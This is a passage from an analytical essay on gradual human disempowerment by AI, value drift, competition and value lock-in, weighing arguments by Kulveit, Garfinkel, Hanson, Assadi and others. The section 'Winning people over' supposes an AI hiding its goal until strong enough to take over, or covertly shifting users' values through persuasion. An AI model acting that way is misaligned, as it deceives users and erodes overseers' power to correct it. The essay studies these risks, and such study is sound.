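If people become alarmed once they have lost 20% of their influence, they have about 9 years to act in the fast case and 47 in the slow one. If they need 20 years to organise, only the slow decline gives them enough time. But if they become alarmed only once they have lost 60%, they are too late in both cases, because a slower decline delays the alarm as well as the deadline.

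People can hand over decisions and keep the power to take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic means of restoring it. A company that hires an accountant can dismiss her, but it would lose that power in practice if nobody else could do the accounts any longer. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, expects a similar loss of ability on a large scale, with people becoming unable to think critically, make decisions and even care for one another as AI overtakes them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that human institutions get worse at exercising judgement each time a government decision bypasses people, until people can still vote but can't contest what the AI decides.

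These are predictions, and people have given up plenty of skills, such as shoeing horses, without losing control of anything important. The worry is about the particular skills people would need to take decisions back.

### Losing influence without a revolt

The best-known account of how people might lose that power is Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They don't assume that AIs plot against anyone or suddenly become far more capable. Their argument has six steps:

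1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems serving them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AIs may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
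5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when rich companies lobby governments for weaker rules.
6. People may end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends most on the second step. For over a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Firms make coffee for ordinary people because those people have money, and they have it mainly because firms need their work. Governments have also needed citizens to pay taxes and fight wars. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, but machines could take over the soldiers' work.

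Kulveit and colleagues' closest evidence is the "rentier state", a country that lives on something like oil revenue and so depends less on taxing its citizens. Such states tend to answer to their citizens less. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can go on serving people after they need them less. (Norway also still taxes its citizens heavily, so it isn't a pure test.)

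The part of the argument about culture is closest to value drift. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. If AIs can create ideas and pass them to each other, a creed could spread even while destroying the people who held it. AI could also speed up cultural change. Societies took years to learn to distrust spam and online propaganda, and they may have less time to learn about the next threat.

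People could lose influence in this way while keeping their values. Kulveit and colleagues compare this outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence within the states where they live. People in that position can see what is happening and judge it by their old values, but lack the power to act.

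The obvious remedies can make matters worse. If AI takes most jobs, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then rely on the government for their living, and because it would no longer need their taxes, they would lose some of their influence over it.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major business decisions that AIs make, and how complicated laws have become. But they admit that we have no outside reference point for measuring how well many of these systems serve people. This is a particular problem with culture, because culture shapes the preferences we would use to judge it.

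### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. They show a society moving towards catastrophe without serious opposition, though people facing upheaval usually organise, and others organise against them. He thinks even the expectation of very powerful AI could set off major conflict before it arrives, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose influence smoothly, and correction requires resistance. But conflict could also turn a slow change into a sudden one, and the people who wanted to keep the old values might lose.

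A different objection is that a few people would hold power, rather than everyone losing it. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* points out that even if wages disappeared, some people would still own shares and receive the profits. It also questions why the heads of governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control if they had honest AIs to warn them. Its guess is that everyone losing power, even after people had solved the technical problem of aligning AI, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

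Readers raised the same objection in the forum thread *Gradual disempowerment*. One asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people instead of building gold statues to AI gods. A co-author of the paper replied that people could become seriously disempowered without any of the critic's assumptions failing completely, but that the one about AI rights would probably start to fail first. If AIs could own property, the profits would no longer all go to people.

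Even if the critics are right, most people would lose the power to correct a drift in values, and the outcome would depend on the remaining owners' values, which could drift too.

The critic in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and get help from AI, whereas a coup might be over before anyone could respond. The critic then imagines how this could fail. Companies that hand more control to their AIs do better, and people like to believe in what they are already doing. They start to say that if an AI wants to make paperclips, that may be as good a use of resources as any. They choose AIs that play down the loss and treat warnings as personal attacks. Those who still object launch fewer companies and become a shrinking minority. The powerful could stop this, but they aren't going to die, and they no longer think anything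 is being lost.

The critic found this story more convincing than expected but still thought it unlikely, partly because cultures often change when older generations die, and these people might live for a very long time. But the story explains how correction fails better than the purely economic version does, because it shows why people who still had some power wouldn't use it.

Honest AI advisers might not be enough to prevent this. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued that competition would drive a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly loyal. Loyalty can also be part of the problem. A participant in the forum thread proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that satisfies unwise people's preferences won't make them wiser. A loyal AI may not challenge a cherished belief that its user would rather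 not question. An AI that did challenge it might do the user good, but its makers would then be deciding which of the user's wishes mattered most.

### Whether any generation gets to choose

All this assumes that people could change course if enough of them wanted to. Assadi doubts that this has usually been true. Early farmers were less well nourished and more prone to disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer. Most people would probably have rejected this given the choice.

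Assadi calls a future that competition shapes in this way "evolutionary". Such a future need not be bad, but what helps a group compete is different from what makes life good, and the two could diverge widely. Allan Dafoe uses the term "value erosion" for the risk that competition will permanently destroy most of the future's potential value.

Modern life may make competition look weaker than it is. Rich countries can keep customs that put them at a disadvantage, and technology changes so quickly that the customs best suited to one period have little time to spread before the next. If growth eventually stops, people may have less wealth to spare, and the best-suited customs may have more time to spread.

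World government, strong coordination and a strong defensive advantage could each prevent competition from deciding the future, and Assadi uses them to calculate a minimum risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that no world government will arise, a 70% chance that coordination will then fail too, and a 50% chance that defence will then have no strong advantage. If competition would decide the future if none of the three appeared, they should put the risk at 21% or more, leaving aside extinction. To get the risk below 1%, they would have to give each safeguard about a 79% chance of appearing when any earlier ones had failed.

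People can sometimes coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot every day. They enforced the rules themselves, and they could see from one another's boats whether everyone was following them. Countries that agreed not to let AI replace human officials would find it much harder to check that the others were keeping their word.

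Ben Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's research, concludes that as long as competition or random drift remains strong, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future". He therefore finds it misleading to say that AI would make humanity lose control of its future, because humanity has never had much control over it. He suggests worrying instead that individuals will have unusually little influence over their own lives, that people will be unusually dissatisfied with their world, or that humanity will miss a rare chance to coordinate and settle some things permanently. Missing that chance would be bad only if people would have used it to choose something better than what happened without it.

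This weakens the case for slow change. The hunter-gatherers had thousands of years to object to farming, and many probably did, but no group could stop the others from farming.

### Whether AI is a special case

Hanson thinks new humans with new values are no less of a problem than new AIs, so he sees no reason for people who worry about value drift to focus on AI. An AI could in principle have any values, but he expected early AIs to take on roles similar to ours, including many that humans used to fill. He thought this would keep their values closer to ours for a while.

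Hanson accepted that AI might speed up change, and that this would matter to people who discount the future at an intermediate rate. Suppose values would take 300 years to drift a certain distance without AI and 30 years with it. To someone who discounts by 1% a year, the loss from that drift counts for about 5% of its full weight if it takes 300 years and about 74% if it takes 30. But Hanson thought that people who care about others should discount by how much has changed, not by how many years have passed. Both losses then come after the same amount of change and count equally.

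That is a reasonable way to think about how much distant people matter to us, but it leaves out correction, which takes calendar time. Children still need about twenty years to grow up, and voters may wait years between elections. If AI fits three centuries of change into thirty years, people have a tenth as many elections to object in. Faster change would do no harm if people could also deliberate ten times faster. Emulated people on fast computers might manage that, but ordinary people could not, at least without a great deal of help.

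In his reply to Hanson, Garfinkel says he thinks human biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values, and AI systems need not share them. Someone afraid that future agents will have very different and very bad values therefore has good reason to focus on AI. These biases may also help human societies correct their values. If a society drifts into contempt for friendship, its children will probably still be born wanting friends, and each generation will contain people who feel that something is missing. A society of AIs might have no such source of dissent.

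Genetic engineering would remove this protection from humans too, as Hanson could reply, but people would have to choose to use it, whereas AIs would lack human biology from the start. Garfinkel's argument seems stronger on this point.

The two men disagree less about history. Garfinkel doubts that drifting values have been the main cause of long-run change. Farming, for example, was a new technology that changed how people lived, and some of their values changed as a result. They didn't take it up because they had become keener on hierarchy or more willing to risk disease. Another participant replied that vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in China for centuries, and that this matters a great deal if factory farming is a major source of suffering. Garfinkel agreed that such differences can be important and last a long time, but thought technology and economics mattered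 more over longer periods.

If he is right, people who want to protect their values shouldn't watch only for arguments against those values. The farmers' values may have changed long after the decisions that made the change likely, by which time it was too late to go back.

### Winning people over

An AI could also change people's values without taking any power from them. One researcher imagines an AI that wants to see red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could hide this wish until it was strong enough to take over the world. But it could also try to spread its taste by designing a flag, inventing slang or making videos. If it talked to billions of people every day, it could take that taste for granted in conversation. It might prefer a small but likely influence on the future to a slim chance of controlling everything.

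An AI that campaigns openly is easier to notice than one that is waiting to attack, so it should be easier to correct. However, successful persuasion changes the people who would have to object. If the AI only wanted people to adopt red stripes as a symbol, the change would do no harm, and it could benefit both sides if people enjoyed the stripes. It would be different if the AI wanted everyone to spend their lives painting them.

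Whether today's chatbots have such effects is an empirical question. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines patterns of disempowerment in real chatbot use and helps define what researchers should look for. On its account, deferring to an AI isn't always disempowering, but it is if, for example, it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that aren't authentically their own. A person can act very effectively and still be disempowered in this sense if someone has manipulated them into wanting what they pursue. People can also be fully empowered in a world that doesn't match their values.

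This tests how people came to hold their values, so it fits the view that the process matters. But conversation records alone can't show what users would have thought without the chatbot, or whether the effect lasted.

Experiments on persuasion can measure an effect more directly, but they usually measure a change of opinion rather than a change of values. Suppose researchers ask people how strongly they support a new railway, let them talk to a chatbot for ten minutes, then ask again and find that average support has risen from 40 to 52 out of 100. People may have learned that the railway would cost less than they thought, in which case their beliefs have changed but not their values. They may also have forgotten the conversation a month later. Even if their support lasted for years, researchers would learn little from it about what people ultimately care about.

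To detect value drift, researchers would have to give some people a chatbot and others none, follow both groups for years, and ask about choices the chatbot had never discussed. For example, they could ask what share of their income people would give up to live near their friends. If the chatbot users' average answer fell from 20% to 15% while the other group's stayed at 20%, the chatbot would probably have changed something deeper than an opinion. The users' ultimate values might still be the same, since they might want company as much as ever and now get it from the chatbot. And if nearly everyone used chatbots, researchers would struggle to find a comparison group.

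### The danger of stopping drift

Advanced AI might make it possible for the first time to prevent value drift altogether, rather than correct it afterwards. Assadi, citing a 2022 paper on lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives several reasons. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, but an AI need not age and could copy itself. It could use error correction to preserve a detailed record of its makers' values indefinitely. If its goals drifted anyway, someone could restore an earlier version. Unlike books, AIs could enforce a founder's words as well as preserve them.

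Assadi would count this as humanity choosing its future if some group of people had decided what goals to give the AIs. But the group might be small, and it might be wrong. Assadi also quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on the danger of a totalitarian world government. Its people, and even its leaders, would have no outside world in which to see that a better way of life was possible. The government could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation might make it more secure.

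Mistaken values that are locked in are as hard to correct as values that have drifted, and for the same reasons. Correction requires someone who holds a better standard, sees the mistake and has the power to act, and a thorough lock-in would prevent all three. Suppose there is a 25% chance that our present values contain a mistake that would reduce the future's worth from 100 to 50. Locking them in is then worth 87.5 on average. Suppose also that if we left them open, people would always find the mistake but might drift into a future worth 20. Locking in is better only if the chance of that drift is above about 16%. A society that was worse at finding its mistakes would lose less by locking in its values.

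Lock-in might also fail. Powerful agents will probably build successors, and agents that check that each successor shares their values may grow more slowly than agents that don't. If so, competition would favour agents that let their values change. A patient agent might avoid this by competing as hard as everyone else and pursuing its own values later, but only if its values survived in the meantime. The safest way to protect a lock-in would be to have no rivals, which raises Caplan's worry again.

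Building AIs that want whatever people want at the time would not solve the problem either, because those AIs would also influence what people want. One forum writer compares this to fixing a weather vane to the front of a self-driving car and programming the car to go wherever the vane points. The writer wonders whether people could instead preserve a few abstract features of a good human life and leave the rest open.

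People could also fix only a rule about how values may change. For example, any change in the goals of the AIs that run a society might need to win two votes 30 years apart. A passing craze would probably fade before the second vote, while supporters of a reform with good arguments would have time to persuade people. But a change that came from slow drift could easily pass both votes, because the second generation of voters might want it even more than the first.
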